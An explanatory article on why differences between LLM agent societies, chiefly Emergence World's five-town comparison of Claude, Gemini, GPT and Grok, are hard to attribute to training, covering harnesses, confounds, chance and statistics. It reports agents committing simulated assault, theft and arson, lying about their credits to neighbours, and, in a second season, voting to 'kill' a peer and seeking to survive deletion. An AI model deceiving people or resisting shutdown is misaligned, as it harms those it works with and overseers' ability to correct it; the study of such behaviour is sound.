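# Why differences between language models in simulated societies are hard to attribute to their training

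## What does it mean to attribute a simulated society's outcome to a model?

A simulated society is a computer environment in which several artificial agents interact with one another and with shared resources over many turns. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to control these agents. The model generates what a shopkeeper says to a neighbour or how a villager votes, and the researchers record what happens to the town. Some then rerun the simulation with another company's model and get a different outcome. Attributing that difference means identifying its cause, which may be the model, how its developer trained it, or something else that changed along with the model.

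Agent-based modelling is older than language models. As Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, local rules for individual agents give rise to patterns in the whole population. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that a simple rule about neighbours is enough to produce segregated districts, and anyone who doubted his result could read the rule. A language model replaces such a rule with billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read in the same way, so a researcher who wants to know why a simulated town collapsed has to run experiments. Wu and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether such agents vary as much as people do. A comparison between models does not need to settle that question, because agents that resemble no human population may still behave differently from one another, and that difference still has a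 cause.

### How an agent takes a turn

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make an agent of it, a programmer runs it in a loop inside a piece of code, the harness. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put this as an equation: an agentic language model is a language model plus a harness. (Many programmers call the same code a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) records how much confusion the two words cause.)

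A turn begins when the harness builds a prompt that gives the agent's role (its character, profession and goals), describes its surroundings, includes some stored memories and lists the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a line in a fixed format that requests an action such as sending a message or casting a vote. The harness checks the request, carries it out or rejects it, updates the state of the world and saves a record. Then it builds the next prompt, which includes the result. In the usual set-up, the model's weights don't change during the simulation, so whatever an agent has "learned" by day ten is text that the harness stored and put back in the prompt.

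*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), whose five-town comparison became widely known, gives each agent a role such as engineer or conflict mediator, three memory systems, access to live weather and news, and more than 120 tools. Agents can vote only at the town hall, and the harness blocks any attempt to vote elsewhere, whatever the model writes.

When several such loops share one environment, one agent's output becomes part of another agent's prompt. A threat made on Monday is stored in a neighbour's memory and may change a vote on Friday. An environment with its own agents and history is a world, and one execution of a world from start to finish is a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of outputs and tool calls, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, a booking agent can write that it has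 booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Likewise, in a simulated town, speeches about fairness are part of the transcript, while the final distribution of food is part of the outcome.

### Smallville and Project Sid

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) introduced Smallville, a simulated town that much later work builds on. Its 25 agents all ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. The harness logged what each agent perceived. The full log would not fit into a prompt, so the harness scored each memory for recency, importance (which the model rated from 1 to 10) and relevance to the moment, and included the highest-scoring memories in the prompt. It also periodically prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories and to make plans, and it stored those too. The researchers made one agent want to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days,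 the invitation reached twelve other agents, and five of them came.

A good part of this is due to the harness. One hundred human judges ranked interview answers from several versions of the agents, all running on the same model. They ranked the full version most believable and the version without memory, planning or reflection least believable. All versions answered from one recorded history. Park and colleagues did not rerun the town for each version because the runs would have diverged into different states, making the versions hard to compare. Anyone who compares models by running a separate town for each one faces the same difficulty.

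A year later, *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) placed populations of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. In one experiment, 25 agents paid tax out of their belongings while three others campaigned for or against taxation before a vote. In one run, the vote lowered the tax rate from 20% to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell from 20% of an agent's inventory to 9%. The team ran each version of this experiment four times but followed the spread of a mock religion in only one run, with 500 agents.

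*Project Sid* also includes an early comparison of models. Agents running on GPT-4o, then the newest model the team had, collected a wider range of Minecraft objects than agents on older models. This is a difference in capability, or what a model is able to do. The differences that attract attention in simulated societies are usually in disposition, or what a model tends to choose when it could do otherwise. A society's outcome can depend on both. For example, a town may starve because its agents would not share food, or because they never worked out how to get any.

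### What changes along with the model's name

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and each error slightly adjusts its weights. Fine-tuning is all later training, including imitation of sample answers, training on people's preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at any point in this process. Training ordinarily ends before a simulation begins, and the harness then shapes the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

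Swapping one model for another can take a single line of code, but it can change more than the weights. The new weights come from different pretraining text and fine-tuning. The new model may also have a different reasoning mode, different sampling settings (which govern how much chance enters the choice of each word), a different limit on how much text it can take in at once, and a different version history. Weights and settings together make up a model configuration. Akkil and colleagues swapped configurations when they varied, in their words, "only the underlying foundation model".

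Settings can matter as much as a change of model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) covers puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize, the outside organisation that runs the benchmark, has since found something similar. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives the newer model's best score as 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own context features. Both results come from single agents solving puzzles, not from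 simulated societies. A simulated town that runs for weeks on stored memories has, if anything, more places where such settings could affect the outcome.

### The causal effect of a model

Let *Y* be the outcome that a researcher measures in a run, for instance the number of agents alive on the last day. Let *m* be the model configuration and *c* everything else: the harness, the roles, the starting resources, events from outside. Chance enters every run too, so the quantity of interest is the average of *Y* over many runs, written E[*Y*(*m*, *c*)]. The causal effect of using model A instead of model B is

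E[*Y*(A, *c*)] − E[*Y*(B, *c*)]

with the same *c* on both sides. If seven agents survive on average under A and four under B, the effect is three agents. No one can observe it in a single run, because a run that used A cannot also have used B. Researchers have to estimate it from separate runs and make sure that *c* really was the same in all of them.

A confound is something that changes along with the model and could itself explain the difference. Suppose a driver fits new tyres on the day the snow melts. The car stops sooner, but the driver cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to the tyres. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how, in September 2026, news outlets including The Next Web compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra was tested in the harness with OpenAI's features, while Sol was tested in the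 standard one. With both models in the standard harness, the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55. Astra is still far ahead, so the confound inflated a real difference, but nobody could have known that from the two headline numbers.

In an interaction effect, the effect of one factor depends on another. Winter tyres shorten the stopping distance on snow and lengthen it on a warm, dry road, so their effect depends on the road. ARC Prize's results for Astra show an interaction between reasoning effort and harness. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum lifted Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% in the other. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since a score of 98% has almost no room to rise. Even so, a researcher who had tried only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. If the effect of a model depends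 in this way on the prompt or on the other agents, then E[*Y*(A, *c*)] − E[*Y*(B, *c*)] varies with *c*, and "the effect of the model" refers to a set of values, one for each *c*.

### Six claims of rising strength

Someone who reports that two models produced different societies could be making any of six claims. Each claim after the first needs evidence that the previous one does not.

1. These runs differed. The logs are enough to establish this, provided the researchers counted the same events in both worlds. One run per model will do, and the claim stays true even if the difference was pure luck.

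2. Reruns would differ in the same way. This takes several runs of each world. Imagine a town that collapses in half of its runs whichever model is in charge. Two single runs, one per model, would then end differently half of the time, and each time it would look as if the models had done it. *Project Sid* offers some evidence at this level for its tax experiment, with four runs per version, and none for its religion.

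3. Swapping the model configuration caused the difference. Repetition cannot show this by itself, because a confound that is present in every run survives any number of reruns. The researchers have to hold the harness, the roles, the starting state and outside events constant, or let them vary at random in a way that favours neither model.

4. The weights caused it, and the settings did not. Here the researchers must match the reasoning mode, sampling, context limit and the rest, or vary them separately from the weights. It is not obvious what matching means. One option gives every model an identical, minimal interface. The other gives each model the features its developer built for it, on the ground that a model which OpenAI trained to keep its earlier reasoning is at a disadvantage without it. ARC Prize now reports both, as answers to two separate questions.

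5. The difference holds across prompts, populations and environments. A perfectly controlled comparison in one town cannot establish this, since it has tried only one *c*. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that the wording of a persona, the way a harness shortens memories or the choice of available tools "can quietly dominate results". They have in mind simulations that stand in for human beings, but a comparison of models runs through the same machinery. The evidence has to come from rewritten prompts, other mixtures of agents and other worlds.

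6. A particular training stage or body of data caused it. Two companies' finished models differ in pretraining text, in fine-tuning and usually in size, all at once, so no comparison between them can isolate one ingredient, however many towns it covers. That takes models which share everything except the ingredient in question, such as checkpoints from before and after one stage of fine-tuning. An experiment of this kind may show a cause at work in one narrow setting and leave its reach elsewhere open. The temptation to skip it is as old as Smallville. Park and colleagues noticed that their agents were oddly formal and agreed to nearly everything, and they suggested that instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on examples of obeyed requests, had made them so. It is a plausible guess. They ran no town on a model without that tuning, so it remained one.

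## What did the five-town comparison of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok find?

Park and colleagues offered their idea about training as a guess. In 2026, similar guesses reached readers in the United States, Europe, India and China after Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, reported that simulated towns running on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok had ended very differently. Its researchers, Akkil and colleagues, had a more modest aim than most headlines suggested. They wanted to show what Emergence World, the platform they had built for watching agents over weeks instead of minutes, could record. They state that they did not design the comparison to rank models for practical use.

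### How the towns worked

The comparison used five towns, each with ten agents and planned to run for 15 days. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash from Google, GPT-5-mini from OpenAI or Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI. The fifth town was mixed, with three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Every town had the same ten characters, such as a resource strategist named Flora and a behaviour analyst named Mira, and the same map, tools, weather and news feeds. Every agent began with an empty memory and three credits, the town's currency.

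An agent loses energy all the time and dies if it runs out. To recharge, it has to go home and spend credits. It can earn credits by presenting recent work at a monument called the Victory Arch, where the other agents vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask a neighbour for credits, or steal them. The only other way to die is by a vote of the town. Any proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it, which in a town of ten means the proposer and six others.

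The harness offers every agent three tools marked as illegal, for punching another agent, stealing credits and setting a building on fire. Akkil and colleagues count a crime each time an agent uses one of these tools successfully. The count comes straight from the log, so nobody has to judge what an agent meant.

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and published figures from one representative run per world. The main results below include two figures for crimes in the mixed world, which come from two accounts by the same team.

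| Measure | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end, out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 | 237 or 352 |
| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |
| Buildings that at least three agents visited | 88.2% | 94.1% | 64.7% | 23.5% | 100% |
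| Standard tools that at least three agents used | 72.6% | 76.9% | 56.4% | 21.4% | 82.1% |

On the first day, agents in the Claude town passed about a dozen measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the whole run, they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of those votes were in favour.

On the first evening in the Grok town, one agent punched another, who punched back within the same minute. Five agents had committed violations by the end of that day, and all ten were dead after about four days. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian newspaper report, divides the 183 crimes into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and six arsons.

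All ten Gemini agents survived, although their crimes were still mounting when the run stopped. They also told one another long and elaborate stories that had no basis in the actual state of the town. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly committed any crimes. They didn't vote either, and they died within seven days because they failed to keep up their energy. (Whether they were able to is a question about capability, not disposition.)

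The mixed town lost seven agents. The survivors approved a proposal for a new resident named Lux, wrote a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared.

### Which town did best?

Which town did best depends on the measure. The Claude town ranked first for order and lawmaking, and tied with Gemini for first in survival. The mixed town ranked first for writing, exploration and tool use, although seven of its ten agents died. The GPT-5-mini town had the best record for honesty, with no confirmed deceptions, but its agents did very little before they died. Akkil and colleagues publish eleven indicators because they think any single one would be misleading.

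The towns are hard to compare partly because they lasted for different lengths of time. Most of the indicators are totals, and a town that dies early stops adding to them. Gemini's agents committed almost four times as many crimes as Grok's (683 against 183), but they had 15 days and Grok's had about four, so both towns had roughly 46 crimes a day. Huxiu's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports the same result from the same calculation.

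Even this tie depends on how the rate is calculated. Akkil and colleagues' day-by-day table shows activity on six calendar dates in the Grok town and 17 in the Gemini town, presumably because some of these were part-days. Dividing by dates gives 31 crimes a day for Grok and 40 for Gemini. Violations made up 4.6% of agents' actions in the Grok town and 5.3% in the Gemini town. None of these rates is clearly higher for Grok, and the differences between the towns are all much smaller than the gap between their total crime counts.

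If the two towns had similar crime rates, crime alone cannot explain why only one died out. Agents die only when their energy runs out or the town votes them out, so crime can kill only indirectly, for instance when a thief takes credits the victim needed to recharge. The kind of crime may have mattered, or the way agents looked after themselves. The Grok town's Mira had about 15 credits while it told the others that its energy was at zero and begged for a single credit. It never recharged. Theft had not left Mira without credits, and cases like this are missing from an account of the Grok town as a crime wave that ended in extinction.

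The votes are also hard to interpret. Akkil and colleagues treat approval rates between 55% and 85% as healthy and higher rates, like the Claude town's, as rubber-stamping. The voting rule may have produced some of this agreement. A proposal passes automatically once six agents besides its proposer support it, and the Claude town's 332 votes average 5.7 per proposal, so voting may often have closed before opponents could vote. Proposals can stay open longer and collect more votes when agents disagree, so a high vote count may reflect conflict as much as civic engagement.

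### Who decided that a town had collapsed?

Akkil and colleagues also labeled each world themselves, using a short set of written definitions. For example, they labeled Claude's world "stable deliberative governance" and Grok's "collapse". They have not yet reported whether a second rater would choose the same labels. They plan to have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the worlds too, and to compare its labels with their own.

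The definitions do not fit the towns very well. A world counts as collapsed if fewer than half of its agents are still operating before the 15 days are over. The GPT-5-mini town lost all ten agents within a week, but it was labelled "dysfunction without governance", whose first criterion is an intact population. The mixed town ended with three agents and was not labelled a collapse either. As written, the population criterion for collapse would apply to three of the five towns.

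Akkil and colleagues report that outcomes "cluster" in a few distinct types instead of spreading along a scale. A cluster needs several towns that resemble one another, but each of the five published runs has a different label.

### Lies in the town without crimes

Lies are harder to find in the log than punches, because agents lie with the same tools they use for honest speech. To look for lies, Akkil and colleagues gave all 70,489 actions from the five worlds to Gemini 2.5 Flash, in batches of 50. The model labeled each action by whether it broke a rule and, if so, which kind. The team used only the deception labels, then checked every flagged statement against the town's own records of credits, votes, proposals and actions.

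Outside the Claude town, the classifier flagged 52 statements as deceptive. A check against the records confirmed 21 of them and showed that 14 were not deceptions. The records had nothing to check the other 17 against. In one false alarm, an agent in the Gemini town complained that another agent, Anvil, had stolen five credits and committed arson. Anvil had done both, but the classifier labeled the complaint a fabrication.

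The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. It had 29 flags and no false alarms. Eleven flags concerned two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how the others would react. Akkil and colleagues set these aside because it is debatable whether announced experiments like these are violations. In nearly all of the remaining 18, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits and would soon shut down, while the ledger showed that it had credits left.

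These counts do not show that Claude's agents were the most dishonest. The 29 flags come from about six episodes, because a single false plea sent to five neighbours counts five times. Claude's daily rate was also close to Grok's, with 18 deceptions in 15 days (1.2 a day) compared with four in about four days (one a day). Claims about credits are also the easiest to check, and if all the unverifiable flags were real deceptions, the mixed town would have 21, more than Claude's 18. The judge belongs to the same model family as the agents in the Gemini town, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some of those agents' deceptions and that they have not measured how many.

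The records can show that a statement was false, but not why the agent made it. For example, the confirmed deceptions include a claim by Mira, the agent who begged in the Grok town. Mira may have been running a fraud, or may have lost track of how recharging worked. Akkil and colleagues rule out one innocent explanation, an out-of-date balance in the prompt, because Mira kept up the claim over several turns, but she could still have been confused.

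Akkil and colleagues were right not to use the classifier to count crimes. Its raw totals for all kinds of violation were 1,018 in the Gemini town, 414 in the Grok town and 23 in the GPT-5-mini town, where the log has only two crimes. The classifier counted failed attempts, and it sometimes counted an old theft again when an agent noted it in memory.

### Figures that disagree

Several of the published numbers do not match. The largest gap is in the number of crimes in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues reported 352 in the company's May 2026 post, a figure newspapers repeated, but 237 in their paper.

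The figure of 237 can at least be reconstructed by adding three columns in a table of violations by agent. The table's caption limits the count to punches, thefts and arsons. However, by Akkil and colleagues' own account, one of the three violations listed for a Claude-run agent was an act of intimidation. The project's README, which is older than the paper, includes intimidation in its definition of public disorder. A change of definition may therefore explain part of the difference, though it is hard to see how it explains all of it. The ranking of the towns by total crimes is the same with either number.

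That table counts 28 arsons by Flora, a Gemini-run agent in the mixed town, but the text gives 56. According to the text, Flora also burned 12 buildings on Day 12 alone, two days after another agent had accused it of burning 27. If the accusation was accurate, the table's count is too low. But counting 56 arsons instead of 28 would raise the town's total only to 265. There is a smaller error in the mixed town's deception figures. Akkil and colleagues confirm 12 cases but attribute ten to agents on Gemini and three to agents on Grok, which makes 13.

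The post and the paper also differ on politics. The Claude town has the highest participation in the post, but the mixed town does in the paper. The mixed town's approval rate is within the healthy range in the post, but near or below the bottom of that range in the paper.

Crimes in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues treat the shape of this curve as the main evidence that agents adopt norms from one another, and suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some restraint. But in the post, they mention that the curve levelled off when seven of the agents died. Those deaths left fewer agents to commit crimes, so the curve could have flattened without any change in the survivors' norms.

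Researchers could settle most of these points with the logs. The paper announces the release of the prompts, the configuration and the logs of the representative runs, but in the README the team still promised the data for later. No outside reanalysis of those logs was known as of early October 2026.

### What Akkil and colleagues claim about the models

In defining their measure of crime, Akkil and colleagues write that a high count under identical rules indicates a "propensity" to coerce that is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". This is a strong causal claim that swapping the model made the difference, and the word "propensity" suggests that the model would have the same tendency in other towns.

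They are much more cautious in their limitations section, where they make no statistical claims about rankings and ask readers to take their observations as illustrations "rather than as causal claims about the underlying models". The company's post contains a similar disclaimer. This cautious reading of the 683 crimes contradicts the earlier one and fits the evidence better.

Even when every town has the same rules, the environment can contribute to differences between the models. In a town with scarce energy and a tool for stealing, one model might steal and another might not, though neither would steal in a town with plenty. Studying only one kind of town can't rule out this interaction between model and environment.

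Akkil and colleagues observe that the Gemini town was both the most inventive and the most violent, and suggest that agents "optimized for high creativity and adaptability" may be structurally unstable. This would be a claim about how Google trained the model, but the only evidence for it is one town, and the post's disclaimer follows immediately.

The other limits the paper lists are fair. All five worlds had the same ten characters, the same roles and the same length. Most of the models were cheaper variants, not their developers' best. Counts of votes and punches are imperfect measures of "governance" and "crime". The study does establish the first of the six claims in the previous section, that these published runs differed enormously in outcomes the harness recorded automatically.

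The most famous result also supports the case for long simulations less than it seems to. Akkil and colleagues argue that the dynamics they care about emerge only over time, but the Grok agents were fighting on the first evening, and the team reports that the outcome labels were essentially fixed within the first week. Four days would have been enough to tell the Grok town from the Claude town. Other events did require the longer run, such as the thefts by a Claude-run agent in the mixed town on Day 10.

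### From ten agents to one ruler

No model governed a town in Emergence World. Each town had ten separate agents with their own prompts and memories, and none could command the others. Many readers nevertheless encountered the study as a story about models in power. Fortune (2026) described five simulations, "each governed by a different AI". Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* compared the set-up to the city-building game SimCity and joked that Elon Musk's chatbot would bring total collapse if it ruled the world. A town of ten Grok agents can collapse because of how they react to one another, so we can infer little from such a collapse about what a single Grok agent would do as mayor.

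Other outlets attributed the results to training. Huxiu said that the outcomes closely matched how each model was trained and the constraints built into it, and presented the Grok town as proof of the dangers of a loosely restrained model. *Research simulation*, a heavily ironic German report from heise, described the Grok town as a world to the taste of its founding father. These are claims of the sixth kind, about training, but they rest on evidence for claims of the first kind. The study did not compare two versions of Grok with different training. Opposite results would have been just as easy to explain, since someone could have blamed excessive caution if the Claude town had collapsed.

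heise also got the order of events wrong. In its account, the researchers put the models together in one town because each had failed on its own. In fact the mixed town ran alongside the others from the same start date, and the Claude town had not failed.

Verdicts on the Gemini town depended on the measure each writer had in mind. Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, was looking at the town's 683 crimes and implicitly counted it as a failure when it reported that functioning society broke down in every world but one. Huxiu focused on the ten surviving agents and a divided vote, admired the town's open disagreements, and thought it close to real human society.

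Euronews (2026) stayed closer to the study, going through the results model by model and explaining that agents could die from lack of energy or by a vote. Others treated the events in the towns as harm. OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated rationale that counts the arsons and thefts as realised harm to "virtual communities and property".

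Some of the explanations came from the company. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This cannot be true of the Grok town, where the first punch came within hours. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, was more careful. He told Avaz that the results do not directly forecast the real world, but do show how the behaviour of AI systems can get out of control under long pressure and weak outside limits.

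### A second season

In the README, Akkil and colleagues announced a second season on Emergence AI's platform, with stronger models. They planned to replace the cheaper Claude and GPT variants with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, replace Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and use the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.2. They again planned to include a mixed world. The season was under way by early July, according to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview in the French business press.

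The company released the results of its second season in September. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), published by Bloomberg, reports that there were now seven worlds, which ran for 16 days, and that the researchers disrupted them with phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Agents believed false reports without checking them and voted to kill a fellow agent. When they thought that humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. Barkley gives no figures for individual models, so the new results cannot confirm or overturn the earlier ranking of the towns. Even with such figures, the second season would not replicate the first, because the company changed the models and the events at the same time.

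## Would the same model produce the same society again?

A true repeat of the first season would put the same ten Claude agents back in the same town with three credits each and start the simulation over. The second run would not match the first word for word, but it might still end in the same kind of society. A comparison between models depends on how often repeat runs do so.

### Where chance enters a run

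Chance enters with the first word an agent produces. A language model calculates a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours high scores. Suppose that a model is about to name a tool and only two are in play, one for greeting a neighbour and one for punching it, with the greeting two points ahead. At a temperature of 1, the agent throws a punch 12% of the time. At 0.5, it does so about 2% of the time. At zero, the software simply takes the highest score, and the agent always greets. Akkil and colleagues left the temperature at each vendor's default, and defaults normally leave some chance in the draw.

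A computer's random draws come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Researchers who run a model on their own machine can fix the seed and replay the same draws, but customers of a hosted model often can't. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give different advice to users who seem to be Black or White, male or female. The study used three seeds for each of two openly available models but only one for GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's interface has no seed setting. This probably had little effect on the results, since the study sent millions of separate prompts and no answer affected the next. In a simulated town, however, the result of an unlucky draw is stored in a character's memory and comes back in later prompts. Researchers who can't set a seed can't replay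 a run exactly, but they can still run the town ten times and report how much the results vary.

Even a fixed seed or a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output from a hosted model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two fours first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also add up far more numbers for every token. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can put the other one ahead, and the model then generates the rest of its output from a different text.

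The town itself is another source of chance. When two agents want the same thing, the one that moves first may get it. Flora could rob Anchor in the Grok town only because the two were in the same place and Anchor still had credits, so Anchor would have been safe if it had gone home to recharge a few minutes earlier. The harness in Emergence World repeats a failed request to a model up to three times and waits longer after each failure, so a network fault can delay an agent's move. Language models also do some of the town's administration, including reviewing every blog post and rejecting those judged too thin, and a rejected post doesn't help meet its author's need for influence.

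Events outside the simulation could also change the result of a rerun. The five towns share weather and news feeds, which keeps the comparison between them fair, but a rerun in another fortnight would have different headlines, and an agent that searches the internet may find different pages. Akkil and colleagues point out that researchers can switch these feeds off to make runs repeatable. If every run of every model took place in the same fortnight, nobody could tell how far the results depended on that fortnight's news.

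### How one punch can change a town

Most of this chance would hardly matter if it averaged out, as it does over many coin tosses. But it may not average out in a path-dependent process, where early events change the odds of later ones.

Suppose that ten agents take 20 turns each on the first day, and that each turn carries a 1% chance of a punch until the first punch starts a feud, which raises the chance to 10% on every later turn. The chance that all 200 turns pass peacefully is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. A first punch on turn 10 would be followed by an average of about 19 more that day, and a first punch on turn 190 by an average of one more. The agents have the same weights and the same initial disposition in every run, but someone who saw a peaceful run and a violent one might well conclude that the agents were running on different models.

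Such a feud could start in Emergence World. The tool for stealing takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, and the victim and any agents nearby learn who the thief was. One theft on the first day can leave the victim with nothing to pay for recharging. On later turns, the victim's prompt can include a memory of the theft, the thief's name under a heading for tense relationships and, once energy is critically low, an emergency warning. The victim can wait for the next round of grants, ask a neighbour for help or steal. If it steals, another agent has a grievance and an empty account. Without the first theft, the same model would have received a calmer prompt and might have spent the afternoon at the library.

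Arson can extend the effects of a quarrel to agents who had no part in it. A fire closes a building for four hours. Agents can use the research tools only inside the library, so burning it stops everyone's research for that time.

According to the log of the Grok town, Blackbox and Anchor exchanged the first punches at 18:25. At 19:33, Flora threatened Anchor, and five minutes later it stole Anchor's credits. Anchor called Flora a thief, demanded double the money back and threatened to put a bounty on it. Akkil and colleagues describe a pattern of retaliation that lasted for the rest of the run. Anchor's punch was plainly a reply to Blackbox's. It is less clear whether the punches led to the theft, because Flora's threat was about tax evaders and stagnant pitches and did not mention them. Flora might have robbed Anchor even if there had been no fight. To find out, someone would have to restart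 the town many times from just before 18:25, with the first punch blocked in half of the restarts.

Akkil and colleagues argue that small differences on the first day grew into qualitatively different behaviour by the second week. In the company's post, they add that agent societies hit "tipping points", at which coordination either emerges fully or collapses at once. Their own daily counts fit this only in part. Some differences were already large on the first calendar date, when the classifier's raw totals (which run too high, as its audit showed) stood at 51 violations for the Grok town, 14 for Gemini, five for the mixed town and none for the other two. The Gemini town's crimes rose almost in a straight line, with no sign of a tipping point. The mixed town is the best candidate for one, because 162 of its 600 flags fell on a single date, 8 April. A rerun without that day's burst might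 have had a very different total.

The claim about amplification is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that repeated runs of each configuration had the same overall character. If small accidents on the first day sent towns down different paths, some reruns of the same model should have ended differently. If none did, the accidents probably mattered less than something that was the same in every rerun, such as the model, its settings or its response to the prompt. Both claims could be true if accidents change the details of a town but seldom its general course. We would need the results of the individual runs to decide between these possibilities, but Akkil and colleagues have published only one run per town.

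### Ten agents in one town

The study has ten agents per town and 70,489 logged actions, but all the actions in a town share one history, so they can't show what would happen if the towns started again. With so many actions, almost any difference between two towns would be statistically significant in a standard test that treated each action as a separate observation. The Grok town had 183 crimes and the GPT-5-mini town had two, and the test would put the probability of such a gap arising by chance close to zero. That result would show only that the crime rates in these two histories differ by more than independent actions would allow.

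Statisticians met this problem long before language models, for example in surveys that interview several people from the same household. Suppose that each of *m* agents has an outcome with variance σ² and that any two agents in a run have correlation ρ. The sum of their outcomes then has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

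(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If the agents were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/*m*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing *m* by it gives the number of independent agents that would provide the same information. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so they provide as much information as about 1.8 independent agents.

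Adding agents barely helps. With a correlation of 0.5, a town of 1,000 agents is equivalent to just under two independent ones, and no population would be equivalent to more than two. The same limit would apply to the 500 agents in *Project Sid*'s single run on the spread of a religion. The limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the number of independent observations when the observations are actions. The five towns averaged about 14,000 actions each. If any two actions in a town had a correlation of only 0.01, those 14,000 would be equivalent to about 99 independent ones.

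The value of 0.5 is an illustration, since nobody has published the real figure for Emergence World. One run per model is not enough to estimate it, because the correlation describes how agents' outcomes vary together across repeated runs of the same town. In each of the four single-model towns, either every agent survived or every agent died, but this doesn't show that their fates were linked. GPT-5-mini's agents, for example, could each have starved for the same reason without affecting one another. Correlations can also be negative. When one agent steals from another, the thief gains what the victim loses, so a town's average wealth may vary less between runs than the average of ten independent fortunes would.

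Two of the ten agents in the mixed town, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of its 237 crimes, so the town's crime record is far from ten independent observations. To learn what such a town usually looks like, we would need to know how often an agent like Flora turns to arson, and one run shows only one outcome. The run is therefore the unit of evidence for claims about what a model's society tends to become. The agents and actions within a run are still useful for describing what happened and working out how.

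### What a few runs can show

Suppose researchers run two models three times each, and all three towns on model A collapse while none on model B does. This is the clearest difference that six runs can show. If the choice of model had no effect and three of the six towns were going to collapse anyway, all 20 ways of picking those three towns would be equally likely. In one of the 20, the collapsed towns are all on model A, and in another they are all on model B, so the chance of a split this extreme is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the two-sided *p*-value of Fisher's exact test, and it is above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

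With four runs of each model, there are 70 ways to pick the four collapsed towns, and the p-value falls to 2/70, or 0.029. With one run of each, it is 2/2, or 1. If one of the two towns collapses, it must belong to one model or the other, so the test can't provide evidence of a difference between them.

A related calculation applies to a model whose towns have never collapsed. If each run has probability *p* of collapse, the probability that *n* runs all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest probability of collapse consistent with the runs at the 95% level.

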